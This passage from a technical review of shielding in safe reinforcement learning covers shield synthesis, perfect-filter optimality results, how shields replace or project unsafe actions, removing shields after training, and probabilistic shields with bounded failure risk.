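*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes how to compute such shields. The algorithm solves the game over sets of states. Each set contains every state the agent could be in, given what it has seen and done. This takes a lot of computation, because an environment with only 20 states has 1,048,575 such sets. Carr and colleagues therefore split the environment into parts and compute a smaller shield for each. For example, they split an eight-by-eight grid into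 four quadrants. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check whether the agent leaves safely. They report computing shields for environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle.

### How the requirement is written

Two shields can define the same states as safe and still differ greatly in caution. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies robots that must reach their targets without any two entering the same cell. The robots can't communicate, and each has its own local shield. Each robot sees only the cells within a certain radius and the rough direction of its target.

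Yang and Yoshida compared two specifications, P1 and P2, which both say that the robots must always move to a collision-free state. Under P1, the algorithm looks for moves that are safe in every state the team might be in, and often the only such move is to stay put. P2 lists every combination of observations the robots could make, and the algorithm finds a separate set of safe moves for each. A move then only has to be safe in the states that fit that combination. Because a robot knows only its own observation, its local shield still has to allow for anything the other robots might observe.

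The table shows results for a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, where the robots chose at random among the moves available to them.

| Robots | Viewing radius | Reached targets, no shield | Reached targets, P1 | Reached targets, P2 | P2 found no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 cells | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
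| 3 | 2 cells | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, two robots collided in 72.7% of runs and three robots in 96.9%. There were no collisions with either shield, so P1's extra caution prevented no additional collisions. However, P1 always had a safe action available, while P2 sometimes had none it could guarantee to be safe, especially when the robots saw little. Yang and Yoshida record these cases separately from collisions, and a real system would need a fallback for them.

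Training did not make up for P1's caution. In a smaller test with two robots on a three-by-three grid, robots trained with P1 did only slightly better than robots choosing actions at random under P1. Robots with P2 reached their targets most often, whether they trained with it or received it afterwards. P2 therefore gave the better trade-off, at least on these very small grids.

A requirement can also be stricter than it needs to be to prevent harm. If a designer requires the cart to stay at least 2 m from the wall, the shield adds 2 m to the distance required in every state, however fine the cells are.

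*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* studies requirements that limit position, speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The shield calculates the last three from successive positions. If a car is at positions 10, 14 and 16 at three successive steps, its speed falls from 4 to 2 and its acceleration is −2. The shield must therefore remember two past positions to limit acceleration and three to limit jerk. The paper proves that some tasks can't be solved with less memory.

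The extra memory makes the game much larger. The paper's basic method took 52.8 seconds and about 4.7 gigabytes of memory on one benchmark. A faster method took 2.5 seconds and 131 megabytes by solving the requirements in order. It rules out the positions, and then the speeds, that make a crash unavoidable, and it never examines the accelerations of a car already in an unsafe state. On the hardest benchmark, no method finished within a minute.

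In simulated drives towards a wall, shields that limited more quantities generally kept the car slower, and cars with fewer limits finished sooner. These shields allow everything their requirements permit, so the delay comes from the requirements rather than from unnecessary restrictions. A jerk limit may be worth the delay on a bus full of standing passengers, but on an empty bus it may only lengthen the journey.

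### Recomputing the shield during training

The shields described so far stay the same throughout training. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the shield changes as the agent learns. The method, REVEL, was designed for machines with continuous movements, where a fixed shield can unnecessarily limit what the agent tries.

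REVEL's shield works like the one that Zhu and colleagues built: a simple verified program takes over from the neural network when the network's action could leave the region that the proof covers. Engineers supply the first such fallback, and REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. It trains a network to imitate the current fallback.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield in place.
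3. It builds a new fallback that imitates the improved network as closely as the safety proof permits, and computes a new region for it.

The third step makes the shield less restrictive, because a fallback that behaves more like the network can be safe in states that the network would visit but that the old region left out. The verifier does not have to examine the network itself, which would be far too slow. Anderson and colleagues report that the best available tools failed to verify any of their networks within half an hour.

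On four of ten simulated tasks, REVEL did better than a version that kept its first shield throughout training, and on two of them it did so by a wide margin. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The car with the fixed shield slowed down first, while the car trained with REVEL closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash. Cars trained with two standard learning methods, without a verified shield, crashed into the car in front.

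The improvement took a lot of computation. On eight of the ten tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time computing shields. On one driving task, the network updates took about 16 minutes and the shield updates about seven hours.

REVEL kept the same worst-case model of the environment throughout, so it did not reduce the caution that comes from that model. Anderson and colleagues suggested updating the model during training as future work.

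Later methods make more of the shield adjustable. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) argues that fully automatic synthesis forces hard compromises between safety, precision, adaptivity and scale. It instead has experts use proof software to prove a flexible controller safe, and the system extracts a shield from that controller. The experts also specify sound methods for the agent to draw conclusions about its environment, and learning then refines these methods.

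*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the transition model from the agent's own experience and updates the shield as the estimates improve. Error margins are narrower for states the agent visits often, so these states look safer than rarely visited ones. Changing the shield can temporarily disrupt learning. The agent's reward dropped after the first update, at 1,000 episodes, then recovered as the policy adapted. In an aircraft task, the adaptive method ended with a slightly higher reward, which the paper attributes to slightly riskier behaviour.

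## When a shielded agent loses long-run reward

REVEL recomputes its shield during training because a fixed shield was expected to limit what the agent could learn. Many researchers also think shielding reduces reward, either because the agent can't explore freely or because the shield keeps interrupting it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a shield reduces long-run reward no more than the safety requirement itself does. These conditions are demanding, and most of the measured losses occur where one of them fails.

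### The perfect filter

The theorem concerns an absolute requirement, under which the agent must have no chance at all of ever entering a failure state. Oh and colleagues write the safe set as Ω*. An action is safe in state s if every next state it could lead to, however unlikely, lies in Ω*. A filter φ takes the state and the proposed action, and returns the action that the machine carries out. It is a *perfect filter* if it meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

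- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the agent proposed.
- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action was already safe.

A perfect filter therefore changes an action only if that action could take the system out of Ω*, so it is the most permissive shield that meets the requirement. The definition does not specify which safe action the filter substitutes. When it intervenes, a perfect filter can always brake, or it can choose the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

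Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In the *filtered decision process*, the agent may propose any action a, but the next state and reward result from carrying out φ(s, a). The agent needs no information about the filter, because to the learning algorithm this is an ordinary MDP in which some actions have the same effect as others. For example, steering towards a wall might have the same effect as braking.

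### Why the best safe policy survives

The central claim is that the best return in the filtered process equals V(best safe), the best return of any policy that never fails. A short argument shows why:

1. Take any policy in the filtered process. The machine carries out only safe actions, so the policy and the filter together form a policy that never fails. Its return can't exceed V(best safe).
2. Now take any policy that never fails. It proposes only safe actions, because any other action might take the system out of Ω*, and from there every policy has some chance of failing. The filter therefore never changes this policy, which earns the same return with the filter as without it.
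3. By step 1, the best filtered return is at most V(best safe). By step 2, it is at least V(best safe). The two are therefore equal.
4. If learning finds an optimal policy in the filtered process, the same policy run through the same filter earns V(best safe) and never fails.

Oh and colleagues reach this result through the Bellman equation, which expresses the best value of a state in terms of the best values of the states that can follow it. For the filtered process the equation is

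V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state after the machine carries out φ(s, a), and E is the average over the possible next states. For an agent restricted to safe actions it is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes every safe action as a value and no unsafe ones, so both equations take the maximum over the same options. When rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the best values agree in every safe state.

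Learning rarely finds the exact optimum, but the theorem also covers near-optimal policies. If a policy's return with the filter in place is within ε of the best filtered return, it is also within ε of V(best safe). In the earlier breakdown of lost reward, over-restriction is therefore zero, the loss from imperfect learning shrinks as the agent improves, and the loss from the safety requirement itself remains.

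The agent still needs the filter after training. Suppose the filter replaces every "fast" command with the best safe speed. The agent then earns the same reward whether it proposes "fast" or that safe speed, so the reward doesn't discourage it from proposing "fast".

### When a condition fails

The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that the environment, reward and filter do not change over time. It also assumes that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs and that the conditions for convergence, such as trying every action often enough, still hold in the filtered process.

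If a run starts outside the safe set, no policy can rule out failure, and a filter can at best make it less likely.

If the filter is too cautious, step 2 of the argument breaks down, because the filter changes some policies that would never have failed. The agent can still learn the best policy that the shield allows, but further training can't recover the rest. Small losses may also accumulate. Let δ be the most that an agent in any state can lose by having to take the best allowed action once, instead of the best safe one, and acting optimally afterwards. The total loss is then at most

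δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 reward per step can add up to a total discounted loss of 10. Most computed shields are too cautious because they use coarse cells and assume worst-case disturbances, both of which lead them to block safe actions.

If the filter is too permissive, the agent can fail. It may even learn to prefer a policy that sometimes fails if that policy earns more reward.

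Changes over time cause a different problem. A filter computed for a dry warehouse floor is no longer perfect once the floor becomes wet, because the transition probabilities change and the safe set may shrink. A shield that updates itself during training also causes this problem, because it changes the process that the agent is learning.

### The Safety Gymnasium test

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agent was a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the *Goal* task, it had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing the wall around the arena. In the *Circle* task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle without crossing a wall.

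They could not compute a perfect filter for this car. The exact method copes with about six continuous state variables, while the car's observations had 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle. They therefore trained neural networks to provide a fallback policy and a safety score for each state, and built two filters from these:

- The *value-based* filter uses the learned score to judge whether the proposed action is safe, and switches to the fallback if it is not.
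- The *rollout-based* filter is a form of model predictive shielding. It simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback, within which the car must slow almost to a halt.

A stationary car can't crash in these tasks, so the rollout-based filter guarantees safety if its simulation is accurate. But it blocks a safe action whenever the learned fallback could not stop the car afterwards, even if a better fallback could. The value-based filter doesn't guarantee safety, because its score can be wrong.

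The filtered agents learned using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, in which any violation ended the episode, cutting off later reward. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Return, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Circle |
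|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | Level with unfiltered SAC | None | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Level with unfiltered SAC | Fewer than either baseline | Level with unfiltered SAC |
| SAC without filter | Second most | Level with filtered SAC | Most | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Very low |

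With much longer training, CPO caught up with the other methods on Goal. On Circle it caught up with unfiltered SAC and the value-based filter, but not with the rollout-based filter.

These results fit the theorem, but they test a weaker claim. Oh and colleagues did not calculate the best safe return for either task, so the filtered agents may have matched the baselines and still fallen short of it. On Circle, the agents with the value-based filter did fall short, since those with the rollout-based filter earned more without any violations. The value-based filter may have blocked too much, or its errors may have disrupted learning.

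Two choices in the set-up also favoured the filters. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. They also counted violations only while training the task policy, not while training the fallback, which took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as either task. Training the fallback in a simulator does no harm, and one filter can serve many tasks in the same environment. But a designer without a good simulator would need another way to obtain the filter.

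### The speed of learning

The theorem describes the result of unlimited training and gives no bound on how quickly the agent reaches it. In practice, training stops after a fixed budget, so an agent that learns slowly can lose reward even with a perfect filter.

On Circle, the agents with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others, but on Goal the filter made less difference. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because Circle rewards speed near a wall, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its training on crashes. On Goal, the shortest path is often safe anyway.

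Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found similar variation across six grid tasks in which the agent can't observe the full state. In one task, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the same agent reached the goal after about 47 steps, which gave it a success to learn from. In another task, where the agent had to reach a goal while evading a moving robot, a random agent succeeded in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. A shielded learner in that task still needs many episodes before it sees any positive reward, because the shield prevents disasters but doesn't guide the agent towards the goal.

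*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shielded agents learned about as fast as unshielded ones in its tests, or faster. But it also notes that an unshielded agent may learn more about the environment by trying unsafe actions.

### Adding the shield after training

The theorem requires the agent to train with the same filter that it will use afterwards. A designer who puts a shield around a finished agent breaks this condition. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, measured the consequences in five tasks, which included keeping a ball bouncing, following another car and controlling an oil pump. They compared agents with no shield, agents with a shield during training, and agents that received a shield only afterwards. (They call the last two "pre-shielded" and "post-shielded", although these words more often refer to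 whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action.)

For the agents trained without a shield, they also varied the penalty for breaking the safety requirement, using values of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. The penalty applied only during training and did not count towards the final cost. They repeated each training and evaluation ten times, with 1,000 test runs per repetition.

Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs, but they broke the requirement. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out. In one version of the ball task, each hit added 1 to the cost and letting the ball die added 1,000, but the learned strategy was unsafe. Shielded agents that had trained with the shield did better than those that received it later.

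Several safe actions may be available when a shield intervenes, so Brorholt and colleagues also tested whether a better choice of fallback could make up the difference. The table shows the results for the car-following task. The agents that received the shield after training had trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10.

| Shield | How it chose among safe actions | Average cost | Average overrides |
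|---|---|---|---|
| Added after training | At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training | To minimise overrides | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Added after training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added after training | By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Present during training | Agent chose | 6,912 | Not applicable |

Choosing the fallback to minimise cost reduced cost by 5.3% compared with choosing it at random, while training with the shield reduced it by 39.2%. Override counts would have been a poor way to choose between these shields, because the version with the fewest overrides had the highest cost of the four and the version with the most had the lowest.

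A better fallback achieves so little because the mistake that loses reward may come long before the override. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the left route includes an unsafe shortcut and earns 10, while the right route is safe and earns 6. If a shield closes the shortcut, the left route takes longer and earns only 4. A robot that learned without the shield still turns left, and no fallback can then earn it more than 4. If it had learned with the shield, it would have turned right and earned 6. The left turn causes the whole loss, but the shield never overrides it because the turn itself is safe.

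The shield's timing may not explain the whole difference, because the two shields also worked differently. The one used during training gave the agent a list of safe actions, while the later one corrected the agent's choices. Still, the junction example suggests that timing alone can cause a large loss.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Agents that train with a shield can learn badly, depending on how the shield changes their actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares masking with two ways of correcting an unsafe action the agent proposes. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as full braking or a random safe action, while *projection* substitutes the closest safe action. If all three methods make every safe action available, they have the same best achievable return, but they differ in which actions the agent tries while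 learning.

Suppose steering commands range from −1 to 1, and only those from −0.4 to 0.4 are safe. An untrained agent proposes commands evenly across the full range, so 60% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes half of these to 0.4 and the other half to −0.4, so the agent spends most of its time testing the two limits. Replacing each unsafe command with a random safe one spreads the substitutes evenly over the safe range. Masking can shrink the whole range, for instance by multiplying every command by 0.4, which also keeps the commands evenly spread.

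Masking is simple when the agent has a short list of actions, because the shield can check each one, but it is harder with continuous commands. The survey's own method shrinks the range as in the example, which works only if the safe commands form a box centred on the middle of the full range. If they have another shape, the box leaves out some safe commands, and the best achievable return may fall.

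The survey tested the three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. It used five learning settings with ten random seeds each, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. None of the shielded agents broke the safety requirement. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. Continuous masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone.

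The survey advises against projection unless the engineers already have a suitable mathematical description of the safe actions. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem with no solution, so the system needed a second fallback. Moving an action to the edge of the safe range also tended to leave few safe actions at the next step, and after several unsafe proposals in a row the agent had very few left to choose from.

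Two small tasks are too few to show which method is best, and it is equally unclear which action should replace an unsafe one. In an energy-management study that the survey reviews, a fixed fail-safe action did better than a random safe one. In the survey's own tests, a fail-safe action combined with a penalty for overrides was among the best methods, but according to the survey, random safe actions might still do better.

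### Which action the learner records

Learning also depends on which action the algorithm records after an override. Suppose the agent proposes a steering command of 0.9, the shield carries out 0.4 instead, and the reward is 2. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares four kinds of record:

| Record | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.9 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0.9 | 2 minus a penalty |
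| Safe action | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both | 0.9, and separately 0.4 | 2 minus a penalty, and separately 2 |

On the drone task, the penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides under both replacement and projection. Its reward even exceeded the unshielded agents' average. A constant penalty was enough to improve results. Recording the safe action helped under projection but reduced reward under replacement.

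This result qualifies the advice, in the overview article on shields mentioned earlier, to credit the action taken. That record is accurate, but it can cause problems for some algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, is *on-policy*, meaning it is designed to learn from data generated by the agent's current policy. A recorded action of 0.4 doesn't fit that design if the agent would almost never choose 0.4 itself. The mismatch tends to be larger with replacement than with projection, because replacement often changes the action more. *Off-policy* algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, and the survey recommends recording the safe action only with these.

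With a perfect filter, penalizing the agent for overrides leaves the best achievable return unchanged, however large the penalty. The best safe policy never triggers an override, so it never incurs the penalty, which can only lower the returns of other policies. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to propose safe actions itself instead of relying on the filter to correct unsafe ones.

Brorholt and colleagues penalized their unshielded agents for failures instead of overrides. A penalty for failure has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by taking the risk, so its size matters even in the limit. A penalty for overrides can still cause trouble during learning, and according to the survey, it might need careful tuning or fail altogether in other environments.

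### Why projection can stall learning

In the drone test, the naive record did much worse with projection than with replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem that may explain this, called *action aliasing*. Projection turns many unsafe actions into the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward.

In the steering example, the shield reduces commands of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.4. If the best command is 0.2 and the agent currently proposes 0.9, it should propose a lower one. But lowering it slightly to 0.8 still results in 0.4, so the reward doesn't change and the agent can't learn from it whether to raise or lower its command.

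How serious the problem is depends on where the designer puts the projection. The designer can treat it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do with their filter, or make it the last layer of the agent's own network, which lets the learning algorithm calculate how a change in the proposal affects the final action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same either way.

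The two options differ in the learning signal. For positive commands in the example, the projection is

φ(a) = min(a, 0.4)

The projection's slope is 1 below 0.4 and 0 above it. When the projection is part of the network, the algorithm multiplies the learning signal by this slope, so the signal is zero whenever the agent proposes more than 0.4. When the projection is part of the environment, a separate network called the *critic* estimates the return of each proposal. The critic has to learn from experience that all commands above 0.4 have the same effect, and it learns this only approximately.

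In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the network. With suitable corrections, however, that version could match or beat a corrected version with the projection in the environment across a range of tasks. A common correction is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed action and the safe one. A command of 0.9 then receives a larger penalty than one of 0.8, which pushes the agent towards the safe range. In earlier work they cite, agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

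### Removing the shield

Once an agent has learned to behave safely, its designers may want to remove the shield, because it may be too cautious and a policy is easier to analyse without one. Carr and colleagues tested two ways to do this in their six grid tasks. The agents learned with a shield for 1,000 episodes. In one version, the shield then stopped working at once. In the other, the probability that the shield applied fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent sometimes experienced the consequences of an unsafe action while the shield still blocked others.

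The table shows violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. An agent could commit at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, nearly half of the later episodes ended in a violation. The shield prevented every violation in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 must have happened in the remaining 4,000. Before the removal, the agents had never experienced the outcomes of the actions that the shield blocked, so they still had to learn to avoid them. With gradual removal, fewer than one in a hundred of the later episodes ended in a violation.

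Agents whose shield was gradually removed earned about as much reward as those that kept it. This shows that an agent can retain most of what it learned under a shield, but not that removing the shield recovers lost reward. To test that, researchers would need to remove a shield that clearly lowers reward and measure how much of the loss the agent regains.

Removing the shield also removes its safety guarantee. If the shield's model is right, the guarantee covers even states that the agent has never visited, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned. Without the shield, designers have only a record of past behaviour, and a low violation count in 5,000 episodes is weak evidence about rare situations. They could try to verify the trained network directly, but this was far too slow for the networks that Anderson and colleagues trained. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield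 when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

The robot-evasion task shows why a designer might accept that trade. The shield blocked some moves that had only a very small chance of causing a collision. Agents without a shield made those moves, rarely collided as a result, and earned about as much as the shielded agents. In a task where such moves were also the most rewarding, an absolute safety requirement would reduce reward even with a perfect shield and unlimited training.

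## Shields that accept a small probability of failure

A zero-risk shield blocks every action that could lead to failure, however small the chance. In an environment with enough randomness, that can be almost every action. Heck and colleagues tested such a shield in a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent trained to prefer safe choices had a 12.5% chance of ending up in the pit. With the shield, it never did, but the shield allowed only 2% of its actions, or one per 50-step run. The agent probably spent the rest of each run proposing a move that the shield would never allow.

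In some environments every policy has some risk of failure, so no shield can rule it out. Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of failure, such as 1% per run, and look for a shield that keeps the agent within that limit.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed what later work calls the *delta-shield*. It needs a risk for each action a in each state s. This is the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking a, if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows a if

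δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

A higher δ makes the shield stricter. With δ = 0 it allows every action, with δ = 0.5 it allows any action at most twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an allowed action. A fixed cut-off, such as "no action with a risk above 5%", doesn't ensure this, because in some states every action is riskier than that. In such states, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent take the safest action available.

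Comparing risks by their ratio stops working when the safest action has no risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the delta-shield then blocks every risky action, just as a zero-risk shield does. Heck and colleagues found this in all four of their test systems, so they also tested an *additive* delta-shield, which compares the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk with a fixed margin.

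### Pac-Man with a ten-step horizon

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They learned a model of the ghosts' movements in small mazes and computed the shield from that model. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

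| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield checked only the next ten steps, which was too few with three or four ghosts. The ghosts could gradually surround the agent, and by the time they could capture it within ten steps, there might be no way out. In the largest maze, the shield often rescued the agent, which raised its score, but the agent never cleared the maze.

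With a longer horizon, errors in the ghost model add up over more simulated steps, and the shield takes longer to compute. Even with a horizon of ten steps, computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of failure is often 1 whatever the agent does, so every action looks equally risky and a delta-shield allows them all. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

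The Pac-Man test compared a shield with no shield, so it doesn't show how much of the agent's gain came from letting the shield tolerate some risk. The agent was also very simple. Its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close, and a more capable learner might have needed the shield less.

### Small risks add up

A delta-shield checks one action at a time, so it does not limit the total risk of a run. In one example from Heck and colleagues, a run has three steps and the limit is 20%. The last step has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. Each of the first two steps offers a safe option and a risky one, and the risky one adds a 10% chance of immediate failure.

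An agent that takes one risky option fails with probability 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both raises this to 27.1%, which exceeds it. The delta-shield compares the same two numbers at both steps, 19% for the risky option and 10% for the safe one, so no value of δ allows exactly one risky option. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows both and breaks the limit, and with δ = 0.6 it blocks both, although one would have been acceptable.

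A fixed cut-off on the risk of each action lets risk build up over many actions. If an agent takes a 1% risk 100 times, its chance of failing at least once is about 63%. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. As a result, the agent can reach a state where no action meets the cut-off, and the shield then allows only actions about as safe as the safest one.

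### The coin-flip theorem

Keeping a running total of the risk solves the three-step example, but not the general problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both of the following:

- keep every agent within the limit;
- leave every policy that is already within the limit unchanged.

Their example limits the probability of failure to 50%. A coin flip sends the agent to a left or a right state. In each state, the agent can take a harmless action or one that always causes failure.

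| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0% | Yes |
| Fatal | Harmless | 50% | Yes |
| Harmless | Fatal | 50% | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 100% | No |

Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent proposes the fatal action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with agents that would have chosen the harmless action on the right, whose policy is within the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block the fatal action on the right, since otherwise an agent that always chooses the fatal action would fail every time. But then it interferes with agents that choose the fatal action only on the right, whose policy is also within the limit.

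The theorem depends on the fact that a shield has access only to the history so far and the agent's current choice, not the agent's whole policy. An engineer with the whole policy and an accurate model could calculate the probability of failure directly, but would have to repeat the calculation every time the policy changed, which happens constantly during training.

If the allowed probability of failure is zero, the conflict disappears, because caution on one branch can't make up for risk on another. The proof that a perfect filter loses no more reward than the safety requirement itself therefore doesn't carry over to higher limits. At those limits, a safe shield may have to exclude some safe policies, and the lost reward depends on which ones.

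Suppose the harmless actions earn nothing, and the fatal action earns 2 on the left and 5 on the right. A cheap probe that sends back data before it is destroyed might have rewards like these. The best policy within the limit takes the fatal action only on the right and earns 2.5 on average. A shield that permits the fatal action only on the left reduces the average to 1. A designer who knew the rewards could have permitted it on the right instead, but designers usually compute a shield from the safety requirement alone.

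### Assumptions about the paths not taken

A shield observes only one path, so it needs an assumption about what the agent would have done on the others. Heck and colleagues study three kinds of shield that handle this differently.

The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. At each step it adds the following to a running total:

(probability of reaching this point) × (risk of the agent's choice − lowest possible risk)

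The shield allows the choice if the total stays within an allowance, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable probability of failure from the start. In the three-step example, the allowance is 20% − 10% = 10%. The first risky option uses 9%, and the second would add 8.1%, so the shield correctly blocks it. In the coin-flip example, the fatal action adds 0.5 × 100% = 50% on either side, which is exactly the allowance. The shield allows it on both sides, so an agent that always chooses it fails every time.

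An optimistic shield never interferes with a policy whose failure probability is within the limit. Its safety guarantee is much weaker. It ensures only that, at any moment, some safe policy could have made the same choices along the path so far. In the larger of two drone simulations, the greedy agent that ignored safety had a failure probability of 58.6% under this shield, although the limit was 20%.

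The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else, so the agent has to act safely before it may take a risk. In the three-step example, the most dangerous policy fails with probability 27.1%, which is 7.1 percentage points above the limit, so the shield blocks the first risky option. Taking the safe option instead lowers the worst case to 19%, so the shield then allows the second risky option. In the coin-flip example, it blocks the fatal action on both sides.

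The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit on the probability of failure. It interferes only when some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far, but in practice one nearly always could have. In the experiments, this shield was about as restrictive as the zero-risk shield.

A *saturated* shield fixes in advance which risks it will permit. It keeps every agent within the limit, and it can't allow any more policies without breaking that guarantee. In the coin-flip example, one saturated shield permits the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Others divide the allowance, for example by permitting the action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. None of these is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield,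 but they have no algorithm that computes one exactly for environments where the agent can return to earlier states.

### Growing a shield between episodes

Heck and colleagues instead approximate a saturated shield from records of what an agent tried to do. The *offline* version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and works through an existing log. For each choice in the log, the algorithm provisionally permits the choice and calculates the probability of failure under the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow. If that probability is within the limit, the shield continues to permit the choice, but only after the same history.

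In the coin-flip example, whichever fatal action comes first in the log uses the whole allowance. An action that earns little reward can therefore permanently exclude one that earns a lot.

The *online* version needs no log:

1. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions and records everything the agent proposes.
2. After the episode, the algorithm adds as many of the recorded choices as the limit permits.
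3. The enlarged shield then stays fixed for the whole of the next episode.

The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if it permits the same choice later. Updating the shield immediately would be more convenient but would break the guarantee. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent left or right, and the agent always chooses the fatal action. If the agent goes left, the shield calculates that permitting the fatal action only on the left gives an overall failure probability of exactly 50%, which is within the limit, and allows it. If the agent goes right, the same happens there. Each updated shield would be safe if it had been in place from the start, yet the agent fails every time. The side on which the shield permits the fatal action must therefore be fixed before the toss.

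The limit applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 1%, an agent could fail about ten times in 1,000 training episodes without violating the guarantee.

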